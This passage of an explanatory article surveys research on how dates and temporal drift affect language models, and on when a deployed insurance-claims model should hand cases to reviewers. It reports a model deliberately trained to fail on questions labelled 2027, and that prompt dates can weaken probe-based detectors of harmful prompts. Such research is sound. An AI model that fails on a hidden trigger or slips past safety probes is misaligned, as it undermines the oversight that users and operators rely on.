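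Without help, the two newer models also did poorly on the superseded law, with correct outcomes on 50% and 35% of the questions. For events from 2017, they applied a version of the law that was not in force at the time, much as their predecessors had for events from 2025. Looking up the version by date helped in both cases. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

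The Vietnamese test supports the same conclusion, but supplying new facts works best if someone has already removed the old ones. Phan and Nguyen gave some models both an old and a new passage about the places in question in the prompt. Seven small models with no prior knowledge of the reform still gave an outdated answer 14% to 30% of the time, while five with prior knowledge did so at most 5% of the time. The two groups also differ in size and maker, so prior knowledge may not explain the difference.

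### Changing the date and nothing else

The fourth kind of change is a later date on an otherwise identical input. Researchers can test it cleanly because many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt. In *Dating the Model* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues ran nine models on standard tests once for every date in 2024, changing only the date and using only questions whose answers don't depend on time. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, which they tested over one week in December 2025, varied by up to 4 points.

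A date therefore changes what a model answers, but later dates did not make accuracy worse. Across 27 combinations of model and test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A date that was good for one model was as likely as not to be bad for another. The gaps of 6 and 14 points are between the best and worst dates in a whole year, so two ordinary days differ much less. The researchers compared several disturbances on only one model, and for that model, rewording the system prompt changed accuracy as much as changing the date did.

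In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six openly available models on four tests with nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of questions, and changing the number of questions processed at once switched 4.2%. In the most extreme case, one model scored 49% on a test of following instructions with one date and 73% with another. No plausible date caused a statistically significant loss compared with the baseline date, though with 96 questions per test a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

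The insurer's model may get different claims wrong on Tuesday than it would have on Monday, but about the same number, so deferring claims because the date is late would not help. However, the date can make safeguards less accurate. Zahran and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to flag harmful prompts, and set the threshold so that the probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts under one date. With dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%. With a date in 1963, they flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts. A trigger that uses activations can therefore drift when only the date in the prompt changes.

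A document's date can also affect how models judge it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query. They then added false publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The top ten passages were now 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and a few passages moved by dozens of places. In a second test, the models compared pairs of passages that human judges had found equally relevant. When the passage a model preferred was dated 1980 and the other 2025, the models reversed their choice in up to 25% of pairs on average.

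These figures probably overstate the preference for recent dates. The oldest dates always started at the top of the list, so even a random reshuffle would make the top ten newer. In the pairs, the recent date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so a random change in the model's choice also counted as a preference for recent dates. The shift is also small compared with the 90 years that ranking by date alone would have produced. Still, all seven models shifted toward newer dates, and the larger ones generally shifted less.

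False dates matter far more when the question concerns a particular time. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) reports that swapping the collection dates shown with the source material lowered five models' accuracy by 31.6 to 53.1 points, even when the question wrote its date differently from those labels. The models were using the dates as they should, but the dates were false. When both sources showed the same date, accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no dates. But that comparison also added new fields and an explanation of them to the prompt, and the paper doesn't establish a separate effect of the date itself.

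### Models that don't accept the date

A model might also read the date correctly but not believe it. If it took day 1,400 for fiction or part of a test, it might treat a real claim as an exercise. Zahran and colleagues found the clearest case in these experiments when they searched dates from any year for those that changed the models' answers most. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on a general knowledge test when the prompt gave a date in 3846, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points with a date in 1941. Most of the losses came from refusals, and in many of these the models questioned the date. In one, the model wrote that its knowledge ended in December 2023 while the current year was 3846.

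The year alone wasn't enough to cause this. With the day fixed at 14 July, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 5.2 points for any year from 1 to 9999 on the two tests where it had lost most. The other four models had no comparable losses from refusals. Dates a user might really see caused no such reaction. The models without step-by-step reasoning still answered at least 97% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts they had answered before, whichever date between 2024 and 2026 the prompt contained. For the Llama models, all those dates lie after the cutoff stated in the prompt. The experiment counted refusals, though, so it wouldn't detect a model that answers normally while treating the date as part of a test. It also covered only models with up to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones.

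A model's training data can't show how long ago training ended, so some uncertainty about the date is reasonable. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues asked models questions about 2050, for which the right response was "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that response 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2% of the time. Models also seem to lack a stable internal representation of the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* traced which parts of a model affect its answer about the current year, and found no layer or prompt position that mattered consistently across wordings. Without a stable internal date, a model may rely on whatever the prompt suggests. That would fit the Vietnamese results, where a month in the question changed the answer.

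### A model built to fail in 2027

A date could in principle affect a model's accuracy systematically, not just add noise. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter model school science questions that were identical except for a year label, from 2024 to 2027. They first trained it to imitate a mixture of three characters, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled 2025, and after that on questions labelled 2026. Each round improved the model's accuracy on the rewarded year, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

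None of the three characters ever answered a question from 2027, so the result follows from the construction. Barzdukas and colleagues call it an existence proof. It shows that a model regularly retrained on recent cases can still fail on the next year's cases, but not how often this happens in models that weren't built this way. A real model could behave this way without a label, since probes can separate past from future headlines in a model's activations.

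If such failures turn out to be likely, the researchers recommend keeping signs of the date out of prompts. But this would also make models less accurate on some tasks, since the date led them to the right answer on Vietnamese addresses and German statutes.

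## What should trigger a handover instead?

The insurer's model can use a date to determine which rule applies, but the date does little to predict which claims the model will get wrong. A better trigger would be based on the model's errors, which the insurer can measure on claims whose right answers it eventually learns, or estimate from the claims alone.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

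Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test around their definition of harmful shift. The insurer takes old claims that the model didn't train on and computes an upper bound U on the model's old error rate. After launch, each time it learns the right answer to a claim, it updates a lower bound L_t on the average error rate so far. It raises an alarm as soon as

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the tolerance. If the shift is benign, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most a level δ that the insurer chose in advance, however long it keeps checking.

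An ordinary statistical test doesn't give this guarantee. It may have a 10% chance of a false alarm on any one day, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows if an insurer runs it daily. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the false alarm rate of an ordinary bound soon rose above the intended 10% under continuous checking. Their own test, which uses bounds that hold at every sample size at once, stayed below 10%.

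They also fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, though this alteration looks the least harmful to a person. With photographs in three thicknesses of fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm.

The test assumes nothing about the kind of shift, so it can detect the court's flood ruling as well as the battery fires, but it needs many labels. Suppose the error rate has risen to 7% and the insurer wants to confirm that it exceeds 5%. A single test at the 5% level needs about 440 labelled claims for an even chance of confirming this, and a bound that holds at all times needs roughly three times as many. At ten randomly chosen claims a day, collecting enough labels for the bound takes about four months.

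The average since launch also reacts slowly. If the error rate is 4% for 300 days and 7% from then on, the average doesn't pass 5% for another 150 days, even if the insurer knows about every error. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a new test at each labelled case and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed minimum is only 20 cases, or two days' labels. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, the insurer would have to set δ to about 1 in 3,650, which makes real shifts slower to confirm.

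### Raising the alarm without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error from the input. Such estimates are usually poor. In most of the paper's experiments on tabular data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The method therefore uses the estimates only to separate cases with high errors from the rest. It picks a threshold on old labelled data so that at most 20% of the cases above it are false positives, then tracks the share of new cases above the threshold.

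Amoukou and colleagues created about 7,300 artificial shifts by leaving groups out of the training data and bringing them back later. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. The researchers then trained income models on 2014 American census data from one state and tested them on data from other states from 2014 to 2018. In this test, their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts and 2% of its alarms were false, while averaging detected 1% of the shifts. Because every test set came from a different state than the training data, the census results don't isolate the effect of time.

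The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases the method flags wrongly don't become more common. Suppose it flags 5% of the insurer's old claims, made up of 4% that the model gets wrong and 1% that are false positives. If a new phone app produces letters that resemble the badly scanned ones that used to cause errors, the flagged share might rise to 10% while the error rate stays at 4%. The method still subtracts only 1% for false positives, so it estimates a 9% error rate and raises a false alarm.

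A later date alone needn't trigger a handover. If the second model is a random forest, as in these experiments on tabular data, it treats every day after day 1,095 like the last days of its training data.

Another approach is to test whether the training data determine the model's answers on the new cases. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron into a practical test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to fit the old labelled data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of new cases. With 50 new cases, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 counts for less than getting one more old case right. Detectron then repeats the process on held-out old cases and raises an alarm if disagreeing is much easier on the new ones.

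Detectron needs the training data and must train classifiers for each batch. D3M, introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), avoids both. Its deployed model has a final layer with a probability distribution over its outputs. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from that distribution, finds the set that disagrees most with the model's usual answers, and compares that level of disagreement with the level it found on held-out old data.

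The table shows how often each method detected a shift known to hurt the model. The Detectron figures are for the paper's recommended variant, which uses the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions.

| Shift | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 45% | 100% | 38% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 35% | 92% | 40% | 74% |
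| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 89% | 99% |

Detectron's false alarm rate was set at 5% and D3M's at 10%, which favours D3M. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

D3M's evaluation is more relevant to temporal shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on later records in six-month blocks. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more patients from other age groups, performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

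A clock can still defeat disagreement tests. If claims include their dates, Detectron's classifiers can disagree with the model on every new claim, as Rejectron's rules could, and raise an alarm even if the model is right about all of them. The proof that links D3M's measure to actual errors has a similar limit. It requires disagreement to rise by at least

2 · (TV + e)

where TV is the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and e is the model's old error rate. Disagreement can't rise by more than 1, so the proof says nothing once TV reaches 0.5. With dates in the claims, TV is 1. The insurer has to remove the dates from the monitor's copy, or restrict it to features that matter to the task.

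Even without dates, none of these methods can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. They compute their alarm from the inputs, the fixed model's outputs and perhaps some random numbers. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, then

P(alarm | the right answers changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed)

so the chance of detecting the change is no higher than the chance of a false alarm. If the court strikes down the flood exclusion and the same kinds of claim keep arriving, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only kind that anyone can identify without labels, and Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the right answers stay the same.

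### From an alarm to a single claim

All these tests apply to a stream of claims as a whole. If the error rate rises to 7%, the model gets 70 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong, and the alarm doesn't show which ones. Handing over everything after an alarm would give the reviewers the same 1,000 claims as the novelty trigger did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest system-level responses, such as retraining the model or auditing its performance more closely.

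Parts of the detectors can help choose individual cases to hand over. Amoukou and colleagues' second model estimates an error for each claim, which the insurer could use to rank claims. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the deployed model tended to be wrong on the images their classifiers disagreed on first. But these rankings are only as good as the estimates behind them, and the insurer still needs a rule for individual claims that works on days without an alarm.

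### When confidence is a poor guide

The obvious candidate is the model's confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied it in cascades, where a small model passes some cases to a larger and more expensive one. The best rule there is the learning-to-defer rule with a margin for the larger model's cost. Ranking cases by the first model's confidence gives the same order if the second is equally reliable on every case. That is roughly true of an expert who is nearly always right. It fails in three situations that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested with images:

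- **The second model is a specialist.** They paired a general image classifier with one trained mainly on dogs. The confidence rule passed on difficult pictures of other things, which the specialist handled even worse.
- **Some labels are random.** Confidence is low on these cases, but the larger model can't predict a random label either, so passing them on wastes places.
- **The distribution shifts.** Some classes were rare in training but as common as the others in the test. The larger model coped with them better, and a learned rule passed those cases on more effectively than confidence did.

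Reviewers can resemble any of these second models. They may be excellent at injury claims but no better than the model on old hail damage that nobody photographed. Confidence also stays high on flood claims after the court's ruling.

A learned rule can correct for some of this. For each past claim with a known right answer, the insurer records 1 if only the reviewer was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. A small additional model then learns to predict this number from the main model's output, so it can decide whether to hand over a new claim before a reviewer sees it. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such a rule beat confidence in all three situations, although even a very small network could overfit its training data. The rule can also become outdated. The model and the reviewers were both right to refuse last year's flood claims, so the rule learns to leave such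 claims with the model.

### Density ratios built from the model's loss

A density ratio can be useful if it compares different distributions. Soen, Husain and colleagues, in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024), start from an imaginary distribution Q on which the model would do well. Q puts more weight on inputs where the expected loss L(x) is low, but pays a penalty for straying too far from the real data distribution P. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution gives

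Q(x) / P(x) = exp( −L(x) / λ ) / Z

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the ratio average 1. The system hands over a case when this ratio is low.

Suppose the model gets 1% of the insurer's simple claims wrong and 31% of its complicated ones, and a tenth of all claims are complicated. The overall error rate is then the usual 4%. With λ = 0.2, simple claims have a ratio of 1.08 and complicated ones 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. A claim for a cracked windscreen on a car launched last month still has a ratio of 1.08 if the model is as reliable on it as on other simple claims. The ratio doesn't depend on how common such claims were in training, because P(x) cancels out.

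The ratio depends on x only through L(x), and falls as L(x) rises. It therefore ranks claims by expected loss, much as Chow's rule does, and Soen and colleagues prove that it reproduces Chow's rule if the model's probabilities are exact. They tested it on six datasets, aiming to keep 80% of cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 90.2% on all cases to 97.2% on those the system kept, while the best of four competing methods reached 95.5%. The advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared when a quarter of the training labels were scrambled.

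The weak point is L(x), which is unknown. Soen and colleagues estimate it from the model's own probabilities, after adjusting them on held-out data. If the model is confidently wrong about flood claims, the estimated loss is low and the ratio high, so the claims stay with the model. The tests used cross-validation and didn't examine how well the rule works over time.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, also accounts for the human expert. It builds one ideal distribution for the model and another for the expert, and hands a case to the expert when it is relatively more probable under the expert's distribution. Both distributions are reweighted versions of the same data, so P(x) again cancels in their ratio. An anomaly detector, by contrast, compares the data with an outside reference distribution and flags whatever is rare.

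The system learns this ratio from labelled cases. Each past claim counts once for the model and once for the reviewer, with a weight of exp(−loss / γ). At γ = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, a right answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.14 if each error counts as a loss of 1. For two kinds of claim, the sums would be:

| Of 100 past claims | Model right | Reviewer right | Model's weight | Reviewer's weight | Ratio |
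|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiplash | 70 | 90 | 74.1 | 91.4 | 0.81 |
| Windscreens | 97 | 95 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 1.02 |

The whiplash claims go to a reviewer first. The ratios would be the same with 10,000 claims of each kind, so rarity itself doesn't matter. The actual method trains a classifier with these weights, so it can score claims that don't fall into clear groups. In tests with scrambled labels, rare classes or specialist experts, the method came first or second in most comparisons. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally. On a set of skin images with a specialist expert, using confidence worked extremely badly.

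The insurer can use this rule only if it has both reviewers' and the model's answers for the same past claims. A new kind of battery fire has no past claims, so its score depends on how the classifier extrapolates from other fires. The score may be right, but nothing in the data supports it. And if the right answers have changed since the insurer collected its labels, the classifier will have learned how the model and reviewers compared before the change. The insurer needs newer data to fix either problem.

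### How a rolling reference set absorbs harm

The simplest form of upkeep is a rolling reference set, like the monthly refit on the latest three years of claims. It keeps new claims from looking stranger as time passes, but it also keeps harmful changes from standing out if they happen gradually.

Suppose garages pad their bills by a little more each month, so that some measure of price rises by v a day. With a reference set covering the last W days and an ordinary spread of σ among each day's prices, today's average claim lies

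(vW / 2) / √( σ² + v²W² / 12 )

standard deviations above the reference average. This can never exceed √3, or about 1.7, however fast prices rise or however long the rise continues. A fixed reference set would eventually make the padded bills look extreme. With a rolling one, last year's padding becomes part of what is normal.

The insurer could make the same mistake with error rates. If its error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month and it compares each month with the one before, the increase never exceeds a tolerance of one point, but after two years the rate has gone from 4% to 8.8%. The baseline for error should therefore stay fixed until somebody decides to change it, even though the reference set for inputs can roll. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows an absolute limit, such as an alarm whenever the error rate passes 5%.

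A detector that updates itself on deployment data has a further problem, which Balachandran's title calls self-poisoning. Even if the detector adds only the claims it accepted to its reference set, any battery fire that slips under the threshold is added too, which makes the detector more likely to accept the next one.

Leaving flagged claims out of the reference set also makes the detector stricter with each update. Suppose its scores are normally distributed and it hands over the most extreme 5%. If it then estimates the normal spread from the other 95%, the estimate is too small, and the detector next flags about 9% of ordinary claims. After another update it flags 11%, and the share levels off near 18%, even though the claims haven't changed. The insurer can avoid this by returning flagged claims to the reference set once a reviewer has found that the model handles them correctly.

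### Random audits

Reviewers' decisions on deferred claims provide new labels with little extra work, but the sample is biased. Those claims were deferred because they looked difficult, so the model's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its error rate on the claims it decided on its own. The flood claims that the model confidently refuses never reach a reviewer, so the insurer never learns that those refusals are wrong.

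A small random sample fills that gap. Suppose the insurer picks ten of each day's 1,000 claims at random, whatever their score, and has a reviewer decide them without seeing the model's answer. If 20 flood claims arrive a day, the sample will include one every five days on average, and the chance of at least one within two weeks is 94%. A reviewer who knows about the ruling will recognise the cause from a single wrong refusal, long before any statistical test detects a change in the overall error rate.

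The sample is less useful for measuring small changes. Over a month, 300 audits give an estimated error rate of 4% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 4% from 5%. Rare kinds of claim may not appear in the sample for weeks. Audits also fail if reviewers share the model's mistake, for example because they don't know about the ruling.

### What a mistake would cost

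So far every error has cost the insurer €500, but a wrongly refused windscreen claim and a wrongly refused spinal injury are very different mistakes. Chow's rule extends easily to unequal costs:

hand over if P(model is wrong | x) · cost of the error > cost of a review

If a review costs €100, the model can keep a €300 windscreen claim even at a 20% chance of error, because the expected loss is only €60. It should hand over a €40,000 injury claim at a 2% chance of error, because the expected loss is €800. A later date affects the expected loss only if it changes the chance of error.

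For software agents, the possible harms are harder to list in advance. One easy approach is to ask the agent to consider them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which Plaut co-wrote, tested this with 12 language models that used simulated tools. Adding an instruction to quit when the agent couldn't rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03, so the agents evidently didn't quit every task.

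This trigger depends on what an action could do, so a new date or an unfamiliar word doesn't set it off by itself. It also needs no labelled data. But it works only if the agent recognises the danger, and an outdated model may treat an action as harmless after it has become harmful. Someone must also be available to take over if abandoning the task halfway would do damage. Because the tools were simulated, the scores don't show how many real accidents the instruction would prevent.

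### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Rules that compare the model with a reviewer also need a current estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, which can vary widely within a morning, as Mou and colleagues' mammography example showed. They adapted the learning-to-defer rule so that the reviewer's chance of being right can change over time. A network estimates that chance from the case, the expert's most recent known result and a memory of earlier results. They tested the system mainly with simulated experts. For one task, they based the experts' accuracy on that of three real people who had labelled small photographs. Accounting for drift raised the combined accuracy of human and model from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the steadiest. Replaying the people's actual answers gave similar gains, though the gain for the steadiest person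 was too uncertain to confirm. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the week, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the gain remained when the system received no feedback about the expert's results, because position in the session was enough to predict tiredness. So a clock can be a useful input to a deferral rule. Unlike calendar dates, which occur only once, session positions and hours of the day repeat, so the training data contain many examples of each value.

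Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets an expert's results only on the cases it hands over. If it classifies a reviewer as tired and stops sending them claims, it gets no data showing when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over a case occasionally just to check. Because they hold the task constant, their method doesn't detect a model that has gone out of date.

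### Dividing the 50 places

No single trigger covers all the insurer's risks, but 50 places are enough to combine several. One reasonable division would be:

| Places | Which claims | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, drawn from all 1,000 | Measuring the error rate and finding changes nobody expected |
| 25 | Largest expected saving from a review | Catching costly errors of known kinds |
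| 10 | Affected by a rule, form or product known to have changed | Checking cases where old labels may be wrong |
| 5 | Most unfamiliar, with the date left out | Finding kinds of claim with no labelled examples |

For the 25 places, the insurer can rank claims by

( P(model is wrong | x) − P(reviewer is wrong | x) ) · cost of the error

and take the top of the list each day, which avoids a fixed threshold that drifts. It should draw the ten random claims first, so that the other rules can't bias the sample. Reviewers could take the expensive claims and the audits at the hours when they are most accurate.

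Auditing ten random claims a day means not reviewing the next ten on the ranked list. Suppose each of those ten has a 30% chance of error, and each error costs the usual €500. Reviewing them would catch an average of three errors a day, while ten random claims catch 0.4. The audits therefore cost the insurer about €1,300 a day in errors it could have caught, or €475,000 a year. A rise in the error rate from 4% to 7% costs €15,000 a day, so the audits pay for themselves if they shorten such episodes by a total of 32 days a year.

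The insurer should adjust how it divides the review places as evidence comes in. Once an audit has found the flood problem, all 20 of the day's flood claims should go to a reviewer, because the model is likely to get most of them wrong. Only ten places are set aside for known changes, so the insurer can take ten more from the ranked list until engineers have corrected the model. It should keep the random places as they are, because those reviews will show whether the correction worked.
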